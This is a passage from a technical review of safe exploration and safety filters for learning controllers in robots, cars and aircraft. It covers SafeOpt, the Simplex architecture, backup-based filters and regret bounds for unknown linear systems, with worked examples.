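With such a set, the controller can use the methods of guaranteed safety unchanged. It plans for every model in the set, and if the set contains the true model throughout, no model error can cause a violation. The risk δ covers the whole run, so it doesn't accumulate from step to step. However, bounds that hold at every sample size still require strong knowledge of the noise distribution, such as a maximum size for the noise or a minimum rate at which its tails shrink. Most work in this field assumes "sub-Gaussian" noise, whose tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution with a known spread, so an engineer who can't justify a maximum disturbance has to justify this assumption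 instead.

### Gaussian processes

In the running example, the designer has to learn one number. In an aircraft, the unknown may be a function, such as the aerodynamic force at every speed and angle, and the controller needs a confidence interval at points it has never visited. Most methods in this line of work get that interval from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point.

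The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values at two points should be. It is typically 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 everywhere before any data are collected. One measurement with a noise variance of 0.01 lowers it to √(1 − k²/1.01) at any point, where k is the kernel value between that point and the measured one. The uncertainty falls to 0.10 at the measured point and to 0.44 at a nearby point with k = 0.9. It hardly changes at a distant point with k = 0.1.

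These numbers are trustworthy only if the true function is about as smooth as the kernel implies. The usual assumption is a known limit B on the function's "norm", a measure of how complicated it is relative to the kernel. The true value then lies within β times the uncertainty of the prediction, at every point and every time, with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), the factor after n measurements is

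β = B + 4s·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s now describes the measurement noise and γ is the most information that n measurements could provide. With B = 1, s = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, β is 2.5.

### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later methods build on. SafeOpt is designed to find the best of many possible decisions without ever trying one whose value falls below a safety threshold. One of the paper's applications was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

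The algorithm starts from at least one decision known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change with distance. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, L is 2, and the lower confidence bound at the starting point is 0.6. The value cannot drop by more than 0.6 within a distance of 0.3, so every decision within that distance is also safe. If measurements raise the lower bound at the edge of this region to 0.8, the algorithm can add decisions up to 0.4 further out.

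At each round, SafeOpt considers two groups of safe decisions. The first contains decisions that might be the best, because the upper ends of their intervals are high enough. The second contains decisions that might allow the safe set to grow if a measurement turned out well. The algorithm tries whichever decision in either group has the widest interval. Including the second group matters because decisions near the edge of the safe set often have low values. When Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which always tried the safe decision with the highest upper end, it sometimes left the edge unexplored and got stuck at a local optimum.

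Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision tried is safe, and after finitely many trials the algorithm identifies one within ε of the best it could safely reach. Their original confidence bounds were extremely wide. With B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, their formula gives an interval after 100 trials that extends more than 1,100 standard deviations each way, compared with 2.5 under the 2017 formula.

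In experiments on random functions, film ratings and recordings from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard algorithm without safety limits often did. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the safety threshold, but the standard algorithm's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) then applied the approach to tuning the controllers of small drones.

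### A proof of safety in one line

A choice in SafeOpt doesn't affect which choices are available next. Exploration is harder for a moving robot because it must travel to a place to test it and must also be able to leave. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, study a rover on a grid. The destination of each move is known, but each cell s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least h. The rover receives noisy measurements of this value.

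Their proof of safety works by induction. Let E be the event that every confidence interval, for every cell and every time, contains the true value. The intervals are wide enough for E to have probability at least 1 − δ. The starting cells are safe by assumption. Now suppose every cell in the current safe set is safe, and the algorithm adds a new cell s because of an old cell s′ at distance d. It does this only if the lower end of the interval at s′, written l(s′), satisfies l(s′) − L·d ≥ h. Therefore, if E holds,

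g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d ≥ l(s′) − L·d ≥ h.

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant and the second uses the confidence interval. So the new cell is safe, and by induction so is every cell the algorithm adds. The rover moves only within this set, so the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

To make all the intervals hold at once, Murali and colleagues divide δ among the cells and between the two functions the rover must learn, safety and reward. On their 400-cell grid with δ = 5%, each interval has at most a 0.00625% chance of failing at any point in the run. The algorithm also admits a cell only if the rover can reach it from the current safe set and return. Instead of a Gaussian process, it uses a local average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however much data the rover has. In a test on Martian terrain data, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing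 and caused no violations. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state.

### From safe decisions to safe motion

When the dynamics are unknown, the controller can't predict with certainty where an input will lead. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) address this by finding a region of attraction, a set of states within which a given policy keeps the system and eventually brings it to its goal. They use a Lyapunov function v, which, much like energy, is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If one step under the policy lowers v from every state other than the goal where v is at most c, the states where v is at most c form a region of attraction.

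Since the next state is uncertain, the algorithm requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the next value of v to be lower than the current value. It checks this on a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. It then adjusts the policy to make the region as large as possible, and experiments where its predictions are least certain, provided that the next state will stay inside the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm explores at least as much as an oracle that knows the next value of v to within ε wherever it is safe to measure.

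They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back beyond a certain angle. The first policy came from a model with too little mass and no friction, and worked only close to upright. After 50 measurements, a neural network policy had a larger region of attraction and performed much better, and the pendulum never fell. This version gives up the proof of full exploration. It also fixes β at 2 to learn faster, so the stated probability applies only to each state separately. The theorem's guarantee for the whole run therefore doesn't cover the experiment.

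The grid becomes impractical with many state variables. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with predictive control. The controller plans a few steps ahead and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that accounts for every plausible model. As in the robust scheme of Köhler and colleagues, every plan must end in a region where a known backup controller keeps the system safe. Here, however, a Gaussian process supplies the uncertainty set.

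Longer plans let the controller move further from the safe region, but uncertainty grows with each predicted step. In a simulated pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues found that four-step plans gathered the most information. With one step the controller could barely leave the safe region, and with five the ellipsoids became so large that the controller was too cautious. They proved that the system stays safe, but not that the controller eventually learns everything it safely could. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they set β to 2 in the experiments.

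### Learning continuously without resets

Before 2025, methods that guaranteed sufficient exploration generally needed either resets or known dynamics. A reset returns the system to a chosen starting state between experiments, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proved that a controller can learn unknown nonlinear dynamics in one uninterrupted run, stay safe throughout, and finish in finite time.

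They assume that the true dynamics and the policies are smooth, with a known limit on the norm of each component of the dynamics. The disturbance is sub-Gaussian and has a known maximum size. The information available from measurements must grow slowly enough for the uncertainty to shrink, which holds for common kernels on bounded domains. The most demanding assumption is that the controller starts in a known safe set, with a policy that keeps the system there under every plausible model. It must also be possible to steer the system from any state in the set to any other within a fixed time.

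In each round, the controller searches for a plan that is safe and returns to the safe set under every model in its confidence set. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain. The real system may never reach that state, because that model may be wrong, but the controller learns something either way. If the system follows the predicted path, the controller gets a measurement at the uncertain state. If the system strays from the path by more than the disturbances could cause, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the controller has measured the system where the error occurred.

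This argument requires a limit on how far the real path can drift when the model is nearly correct. If one step multiplies the difference between two states by at most L, and the model error plus disturbance is at most e, the drift after h steps is at most e·(1 + L + … + L^(h−1)). In the running example, the baseline gives L = 0.4, so the drift never exceeds 1.67e. With L = 1.5 and 20 steps, the bound is about 6,600e, and the controller would have to plan to reach states where the model is very uncertain to be sure of learning anything. The time bound of Prajapat and colleagues grows exponentially with the planning horizon when L is above 1, so a good stabilising controller makes learning faster as well as safer.

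The theorem has three parts, all of which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The system satisfies its limits at all times. The algorithm stops after at most n* rounds, where n* is the largest whole number satisfying

n*/(β·γ) ≤ C/ε²,

ε here is the smallest uncertainty worth measuring, and C depends on the planning horizon and the noise. When it stops, the controller can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to the policies it started with. Larger disturbances require a larger margin. The number of samples for a common smooth kernel is close to the minimum that any algorithm would need, although both numbers grow quickly with the number of state variables.

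Learning the dynamics everywhere wastes time if the task needs only part of them. A second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the reward it can already secure is close to the best reward that any plausible model allows. It always keeps a safe route back to the starting set but doesn't have to take it between experiments. Its theorem guarantees a finite-horizon reward close to the best among the connected safe policies, provided that the controller already has an accurate model of the dynamics inside the safe set.

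Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on models of a drone tracing a heart-shaped path and a car following a track. Over ten runs of each, its total regret was about a tenth that of either a controller that never learned or one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use, because the program checked plans against a finite sample of plausible models instead of the whole confidence set. The main comparison measures regret, which is weak evidence about safety, as the opening example showed.

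### Which noise the guarantees cover

The argument for high-probability safety began with disturbances that have no certain bound, but few of these theorems allow such disturbances. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues assume that noise affects only the measurements and that the present state and input determine the next state exactly. SafeOpt's threshold applies to the true value of a decision, and its theorem also assumes bounded noise. Prajapat and colleagues let disturbances move the system but assume a maximum size, which they acknowledge may be conservative.

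If a system runs forever under unbounded disturbances, the small risks at each step add up, and a disturbance will eventually push it past its limits. Safety at all times therefore requires bounded disturbances, and δ covers only the risk of having the wrong model. The two schools are similar in that both plan for every model in a set. They disagree mainly about whether that set should come from engineering knowledge or from statistics.

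*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows unbounded noise, modelled as Brownian motion, but its guarantee is weaker. The system must be safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each instant up to a finite horizon, but the probability that it leaves the safe region at some point during a run may be larger than ε. The method also needs resets, because it estimates these probabilities by repeating each experiment.

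### Safe regions that exploration cannot reach

All these methods start from something already known to be safe, whether a decision, a policy or a set of states with a backup controller. Without it, as Murali and colleagues explain, the agent could not certify any state as safe before collecting data, so nothing would constrain its first action. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which extends safe-set expansion to environments where the result of an action is random, also starts from a given safe set. The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues needs only one safe control to start.

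The starting point also limits what the controller can find. *BOATS* (2024) shows this with a function of one variable that is safe between 0.5 and 9 and again between 12.5 and 15. SafeOpt is looking for the function's minimum, which is at 14. When it starts in the first region, it finds the best point there but never reaches the second region.

More data would not help, because a Lipschitz constant certifies every point within some distance of a known safe one, so it can't certify a point at 12.5 without also certifying the unsafe points in between. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) concludes that an algorithm can at best explore the connected safe region around the starting point. Some algorithms explore less of it. The one in that paper searches along straight lines to save computation, and it can fail in a U-shaped region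 that SafeOpt handles. Even SafeOpt can't pass through a stretch where the function's safety margin is smaller than the precision of its measurements.

Because of this limit, the theorems define success relative to what an algorithm can reach safely. SafeOpt and the method in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) aim for the best decision within reach. Prajapat and colleagues compare their controller only with safe policies that it could reach through gradual changes, each of them safe. A controller can therefore be near-optimal in this sense and still perform much worse than the best safe one. Accepting a risk of δ does not remove the limit, because the algorithms use that risk to discard unlikely models, never to run an experiment that has not been certified as safe.

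Crossing the gap between safe regions requires trying parameters that may be unsafe and being able to stop in time. *GoSafe* (2021) first explores the safe region around its starting parameters and learns from which states its existing policies can act as backups. It then tries parameters far outside the known region and switches to a backup policy when necessary. It can therefore discover separate safe regions and find a better controller there.

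## The case for starting from a known safe controller

Like GoSafe, most safe exploration methods depend on a baseline controller. This controller provides an initial region in which the learner can collect data, keeps the state bounded during collection, and can return the system to that region after every experiment.

The baseline is useful even when it isn't running. Starting from any state in the safe set, it keeps the system safe, so the designer can replace it for one step with any input that is certain to leave the next state in that set. In the running example, the designer explored by adding a probe of up to 0.5 to the baseline u = −1.2x. Replacing the baseline at x = 0 allows a probe of 0.9. The state then moves to between 0.8 and 1, and one more step under the baseline determines a to within 0.25. With a probe of 0.5, the designer could only be sure of determining a to within 0.5.

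A safety filter applies a check like this to every input the learner proposes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed input preserves safety, and a rule for changing the input if it doesn't. If the system starts in a set that the fallback policy keeps invariant, and the monitor never passes an input that would take the system out of that set, the system stays safe whatever the learner proposes.

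### Why nobody has to verify the learner

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a filter separates the enforcement of safety from everything else the controller does. Engineers verify the fallback and the switching rule without assuming anything about the learner, so they don't have to repeat the proof when the learner changes.

Verifying the learning controller itself by testing would be impractical at the standards of some industries. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a controller meets this standard, engineers would need about three billion hours of flight without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The results would apply only to the version they tested, and a learning controller may change after every flight.

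The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outsiders use over the internet, has a similar problem because its operators can't check every program that users submit. A filter based on control barrier functions prevents the robots from colliding, whatever the program commands. The unverified controller can also be a person. Some fighter aircraft in service have a system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

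Hobbs and colleagues recommend using a simple controller without a filter when it can meet the requirements, because a filter adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. They also warn that engineers who use a filter still need some confidence in the main controller. A learner that keeps proposing dangerous inputs may never cause an accident, but the baseline controller will be running the system most of the time.

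### What makes a baseline valid

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a baseline, or "backup policy", by what it does in two sets of states. The set S₀ lies inside the safe set and is invariant under the baseline. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the baseline brings the system into S₀ within a fixed time T without breaking a safety limit. R must extend some distance beyond S₀ in every direction, so that the baseline can correct a small push out of S₀.

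Their definition assumes that the designer knows the dynamics. A learning controller needs a stronger version, in which both conditions hold for every model in the uncertainty set and every disturbance within its bound:

- from any state in S₀, the baseline keeps the system in S₀ under every plausible model;
- from any state in R, the baseline keeps the system within its safety limits and brings it into S₀ by time T, under every plausible model.

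If the uncertainty set is a confidence set, the baseline is valid with probability at least 1 − δ.

A baseline that works for the best estimate may fail this test. If a is 1.2, the middle of its range, the rule u = −0.65x from the opening example brings every state in the safe set to within 0.65 of zero in one step. The rule is safe for every a up to 1.55, which covers 94% of the range, but not for a = 1.6. A simulation with a = 1.2 would not reveal this failure.

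Engineers often choose S₀ from what they know about the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle at rest in a safe place, an aircraft flying in a circle, and a spacecraft in an orbit that never comes too close to another object. Small invariant sets like these are much easier to find than large ones. A filter can identify a larger recoverable set by simulating the baseline from the present state and checking that the system reaches S₀. A longer simulation can identify more recoverable states, but its predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

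The alternative is to compute the largest possible safe set in advance, without fixing a baseline controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by checking, for each state, whether any control could prevent a violation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that the result can hold under every bounded disturbance, but that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues needed a grid of about 159 million points for a model car with five variables, and they consider the method generally infeasible beyond six variables unless the system has special structure.

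### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for combining a trusted controller with an untrusted one is Simplex, a software architecture for process control that dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, designed for high performance, runs the system in normal conditions. A baseline controller can keep the system within a safe region. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the baseline if the system could otherwise leave that region before the next update. Engineers certify the baseline and the decision module beforehand, but the advanced controller may contain bugs.

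Phan and colleagues applied the design to a small rover that has to visit a series of targets without running out of power. The baseline controller drives the rover back to the last power station it visited. The navigation software guarantees that this return trip will use no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. The rover can keep going while its battery holds at least that much energy, plus an allowance for the time until the next decision. Only the baseline version of the navigation software provides this guarantee, so when the mission planner switches to its baseline, the navigation software has to switch too, or the rover could run out of power on the way back.

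The decision module needs a description of where the baseline works. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies Simplex to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement about 2 m wide. An RL policy drives the robot, and the baseline is a conventional path-following controller. The decision module predicts the robot's next state and switches to the baseline if that state would lie outside the region where the baseline is both stable and safe.

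Handing control back to the RL policy too soon is also risky, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Jäger and colleagues therefore require a minimum time before the RL policy takes over again.

### A car that can always brake

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle illustrates how a filter decides. The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. A stopped car stays where it is, so S₀ consists of the states in which the car is at rest short of the obstacle. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, which is 10 m at 10 m/s, so the state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 10 m away.

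Suppose the learning controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The car would cover 1.01 m, reach 10.2 m/s, and then need 10.2²/10 = 10.4 m to stop, for a total of 11.4 m. If the obstacle is 12 m away, the filter accepts the proposal. If the obstacle is 11 m away, the filter rejects the proposal and applies the brakes, and the car stops with 1 m to spare.

If the model is right, the car can never reach a state from which braking fails, because the filter accepts an input only after checking that the car can brake safely afterwards. If the filter rejects the next proposed input, the car can still use the braking manoeuvre that was already checked. The predictive controller of Köhler and colleagues stays safe for the same reason.

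If the road might be wet, the brakes may provide only 4 m/s². Accelerating and then braking could take 1.01 + 10.2²/8 = 14.0 m, so the filter must refuse the proposal at 12 m. Even refusing may be too late by then, because braking at once could take 12.5 m. A filter that allowed for the weaker brakes would have intervened earlier. One that used the best estimate of 5 m/s² would accept the proposal at 12 m and brake one step later, and on a wet road the car would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

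Allowing for weak brakes makes the car more cautious on a dry road, but learning can reduce this extra caution. The car can test its brakes by stopping on an empty stretch of road, which is a safe experiment. If the test shows that the brakes provide at least 4.8 m/s² in the present conditions, the distance the car must keep at 10 m/s falls from 12.5 m to 10.4 m.

### Four ways to build the filter

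Kim and colleagues compare three filters that start from the same baseline. One of them, Model Predictive Shielding, checks a single plan in which the learning controller acts for one update interval and the baseline then takes over. If the plan is safe and ends in S₀, the learning controller may act. Otherwise the filter applies the baseline. The filter in the braking example works this way.

The second method, gatekeeper, checks the same kind of plan but tries many switching times, up to a chosen horizon. It finds the longest time the learning controller can act before the baseline has to take over. The baseline takes over immediately only if no later switching time is safe.

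Backup Control Barrier Functions (Backup CBFs) make smaller corrections. The filter simulates the baseline from the current state and records h, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then applies the input closest to the learner's proposal that keeps h from falling too fast. For the car, h is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle after the car had stopped. At 10 m/s and 11 m from the obstacle, h is 1 m. If the filter lets h fall by at most 10h per second, the limit here is 10 m per second. Since h falls at that rate when the car holds its speed, the filter reduces the proposed acceleration from 2 m/s² to zero. The filter needs the baseline only for its calculations.

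A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of simulating a fixed manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues explain that it accepts an input as safe if an optimisation problem has a feasible solution. Typically, the optimiser looks for a plan that respects every limit, ends in an invariant set, and starts with an input as close as possible to the learner's proposal. If it can't find one, the controller continues with its last plan. This method needs a known controller only for the invariant set.

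Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft with a similar filter. The spacecraft must stay at least half a kilometre from another, and its main controller may act as long as an optimiser can find a safe route from the next state to a safe orbit.

The filters respond differently as the car gets closer to the obstacle. In each row below, the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds.

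| Distance to obstacle | Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper | Backup CBF and predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| 11 m | brake at 5 m/s² | hold speed |
| 10.5 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at about 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 5 m/s² |

Abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make a ride uncomfortable. Gradual correction avoids this but takes more computation. It also preserves more of a learning controller's intended experiment, provided the controller records the input the filter applied rather than its own proposed input.

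### Why a filter may refuse a safe input

These filters check whether the baseline would be safe, not whether the learner's own plan would be. For example, the car might be travelling at a steady 10 m/s towards a railway crossing that is 4 m wide and begins 10.5 m ahead. No train is coming, so the car may drive across, but it must not stop on the tracks. If the car, treated as a point, drives for another 0.1 seconds and then brakes, it travels 11 m in total and stops on the tracks. Model Predictive Shielding therefore makes the car brake immediately, and it stops half a metre short of the crossing, even though driving across would have been safe.

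With gatekeeper, the filter also checks whether the car could brake later. If the car drives for 0.5 seconds and then brakes, it stops after 15 m, half a metre beyond the crossing, so the filter lets it continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the learner in control in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, as long as gatekeeper's search includes switching after one interval. They prove the same for Backup CBFs, except in states on the edge of the region where the Backup CBF would leave the input unchanged.

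The difference can decide whether a robot completes its task. In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, keeps coming through. The baseline controller steers it into a pocket in the side wall. With Model Predictive Shielding or a Backup CBF, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket once for the obstacle to pass and then drove to the goal. Gatekeeper used the main controller 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for Model Predictive Shielding and 28.8% for the Backup CBF.

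In a second simulation, a car was driving in a clear lane, and its baseline was to move to an empty lane on the far side of another vehicle. Only gatekeeper let the car stay in its lane throughout. The other two filters let it reach its goal but made it change lanes unnecessarily.

The simulations were small, with five trials of each scenario, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, helped to develop gatekeeper. The proofs don't depend on the simulations, but they assume a known model and a main controller whose behaviour the filter can predict. In the simulations, gatekeeper approved an average of six seconds of driving at a time. If a learner changes its policy or adds a random probe during those seconds, the approved plan no longer describes what the system will do. The filter would need advance notice of such changes, or would have to repeat its check when they happen. Koller and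 colleagues found that uncertain dynamics also make long plans harder to approve.

Searching for the best switching time also takes longer. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per update when it tried the switching times one after another, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for Model Predictive Shielding. Trying them all in parallel removed the difference.

### If the baseline is missing, wrong or too cautious

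Liu and Khosravi object that a baseline is hard to obtain. It may also not work as well as everyone believes, or it may be so cautious that it leaves the learner little room to explore.

Engineers can often answer the first complaint with a very simple action, such as braking, holding still or doing nothing. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a self-driving car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fast aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

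Stopping isn't always an option. In Wang and colleagues' example of a model car on a race track, the rules require a speed of at least 0.1 m/s. Their baseline slows the car almost to this minimum while steering it away from the edge of the track. The invariant set is also more complicated than a set of parked positions, because the car must point along the edge or away from it.

Mehmood and colleagues address the second complaint, that the baseline may be wrong. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture doesn't require advance proof that the baseline is safe. At each step, the advanced controller computes a command, and the baseline controller computes a sequence of commands that starts with it and should keep the system safe afterwards. The decision module uses a model of the system to check the sequence under every allowed disturbance. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and applies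 the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last sequence that passed.

The baseline can therefore be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes makes mistakes. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision. With Black-Box Simplex, all the aircraft crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

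Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller always stays in control if its commands never lead to a state without a safe continuation, the baseline finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

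The architecture reduces how much engineers have to prove beforehand, but it still needs prior knowledge. Someone has to supply the first safe sequence, and the checks are only as accurate as the model. Mehmood and colleagues argue that requiring an accurate model isn't excessive, since engineers also need one to verify a controller in advance. The requirement is harder to meet for a learning controller, which is still learning the model. The decision module can instead check each sequence against every model in an uncertainty set, but it will then reject more sequences.

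The third complaint, that the baseline may be too cautious, is partly a misunderstanding. The learner doesn't have to behave like the baseline and can go anywhere in the recoverable set, which may be much larger than the invariant set. But the baseline determines the size of the recoverable set. If the car's baseline braked at only 2 m/s², the car would need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter would intervene more than twice as far from the obstacle. Kim and colleagues note that a better switching rule can't make up for a poor baseline.

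Simple actions and stored commands work best for systems that settle when left alone. They don't work in the running example if a is 1.6. Under any fixed sequence of inputs, disturbances of up to 0.1 spread the possible states over an interval 3.2 wide after five steps, but the safe set is only 2 wide. The system therefore needs a baseline that responds to the measured state. Someone must know enough about the dynamics to design that baseline, unless the controller can learn to stabilise the system while it is running.

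## The case for learning without a safe controller

Critics of the usual approach argue that assuming a safe controller leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe the ultimate goal of adaptive control and reinforcement learning as a truly independent learner that starts in an unknown environment, learns from a single uninterrupted run, and ends up performing as well as the best policy. Nearly all existing methods fall short because they must be given a stabilising controller first.

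Treven, Curi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* that using a stabilising controller instead of the best one adds a cost that grows in proportion to time, while using no stabilising controller on an unstable system adds a cost that grows exponentially. So most research on learning controllers concentrates on the smaller loss.

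The assumption that a safe controller is known may also fail in an emergency. If an aircraft loses part of a wing, a baseline designed for the intact aircraft may no longer be safe, and nobody has time to design another.

### Why delay is expensive

In the running example, suppose a = 1.6, the state starts at 0.1 and there are no disturbances. Without control, the state reaches 11 after 10 steps and about 1,200 after 20. The loss at step 20 alone is about 1.5 million. Under the baseline, the state settles to within 0.17 of zero, so accumulating the same loss would take about 50 million steps.

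The growth does make learning easier. When the state is 10, one measurement confines a to an interval 0.02 wide. With one unstable variable, the learner can therefore soon estimate how unstable the system is, although perhaps not before the system breaks a safety limit. With many variables, the state can grow in one direction while the measurements still provide no information about the other directions.

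### Identify first, control afterwards

Chen and Hazan study linear systems of the form x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where the state x(t) and input u(t) are vectors and the matrices A and B are unknown. At each step, an adversary may choose the disturbance w(t), up to a maximum size, and a different convex cost function. Their algorithm has three phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm identifies the system with very large inputs. It applies a pulse to one input, waits k steps, and moves on to the next input. Each pulse is much larger than the one before, so its effect dwarfs the disturbances and what remains of earlier pulses. The responses give estimates of B, AB, A²B and so on. Multiplying each of these matrices by A gives the next, so the algorithm can find A by solving linear equations.

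Suppose the input strength b is also unknown in the running example, and the true values are a = 1.6 and b = 1. From x = 0, a pulse of 1,000 moves the state to about 1,000, and one step later it is about 1,600. Because the disturbances never exceed 0.1, these two measurements determine both a and b to within 0.0001, but both states are far outside the safe set, which ends at 1.

In the second phase, the algorithm uses semidefinite programming to compute a controller for the estimated system. The estimates are accurate enough for this controller to stabilise the true system too, and the algorithm runs it until the state shrinks to a moderate size. The third phase uses an existing method for minimising regret when a stabilising controller is known. This method adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to the controller's input and adjusts the weights to reduce the cost.

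With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most

2^O(L log L) + Õ(T^(2/3))

for general convex costs. For strongly convex costs, such as quadratic ones, the second term improves to Õ(√T). Here O hides constant factors and Õ also hides logarithms and factors that depend on the system. L measures the size of the system. It is the sum of the number of state variables, k times the number of inputs, and bounds on the strength of the dynamics, the difficulty of steering the system and the steepness of the costs.

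The first term comes from the first two phases. It doesn't grow with T, so the average regret per step still goes to zero. A 2011 algorithm by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári had already achieved √T regret without a stabilising controller, for random disturbances and quadratic costs. Its running time could be exponential, whereas Chen and Hazan's algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The algorithm still requires the designer to know that the inputs can steer the system to any state within k steps, and to supply bounds on how hard this steering is, on the size of A and B, and on the disturbances. The inputs can also be exponentially large, which no real motor could deliver. Chen and Hazan left open whether smaller inputs could achieve the same regret.

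### Why the start-up cost is unavoidable

No algorithm can remove the exponential term. Chen and Hazan prove that every controller, deterministic or randomised, has regret of at least 2^Ω(L) (2 to the power of some constant times L) on some system. This lower bound matches their upper bound except for the logarithm in the exponent, and it holds even without disturbances.

Their hard system has d state variables, each with its own input, so x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t). The entries of A are independent random numbers. A controller that knew A could set u = −A·x and bring the state to zero in one step, but a learner has to discover A from its effects. Each step reveals how A acts on at most two new directions, the current state and the current input. After d/8 steps, the learner has seen how A acts on at most a quarter of the directions.

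The learner can't predict what A will do to the part of the state in unexplored directions, so it can't cancel the result. With high probability, the squared length of this part at least doubles at every step. If a system with 800 variables starts at distance 1 from zero, its squared distance after 100 steps is at least 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. Randomising the inputs doesn't help, because a randomised controller is equivalent to a deterministic one drawn at random before the run.

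The same growth would take the system past any realistic safety limit, whatever the controller did. But this is a worst case, in which every variable affects every other unpredictably. An engineer who knows the physics of a machine and is missing only a few coefficients has a much easier problem.

A stabilising controller removes the exponential term. Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, assume the learner has one and identify the system by adding random inputs of +1 or −1 to the controller's inputs for about T^(2/3) steps. The controller keeps the state bounded throughout, so the random inputs never have to grow. Their algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3), multiplied by a polynomial in the system's parameters.

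*Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) brings together the bounds for known and unknown systems. The table compares only how regret grows with T and leaves out the other factors.

| What the learner knows at the start | General convex costs | Strongly convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics | √T | a power of log T |
| A stabilising controller | T^(2/3) | √T |
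| Only bounds on the system | 2^O(L log L) + T^(2/3) | 2^O(L log L) + √T |

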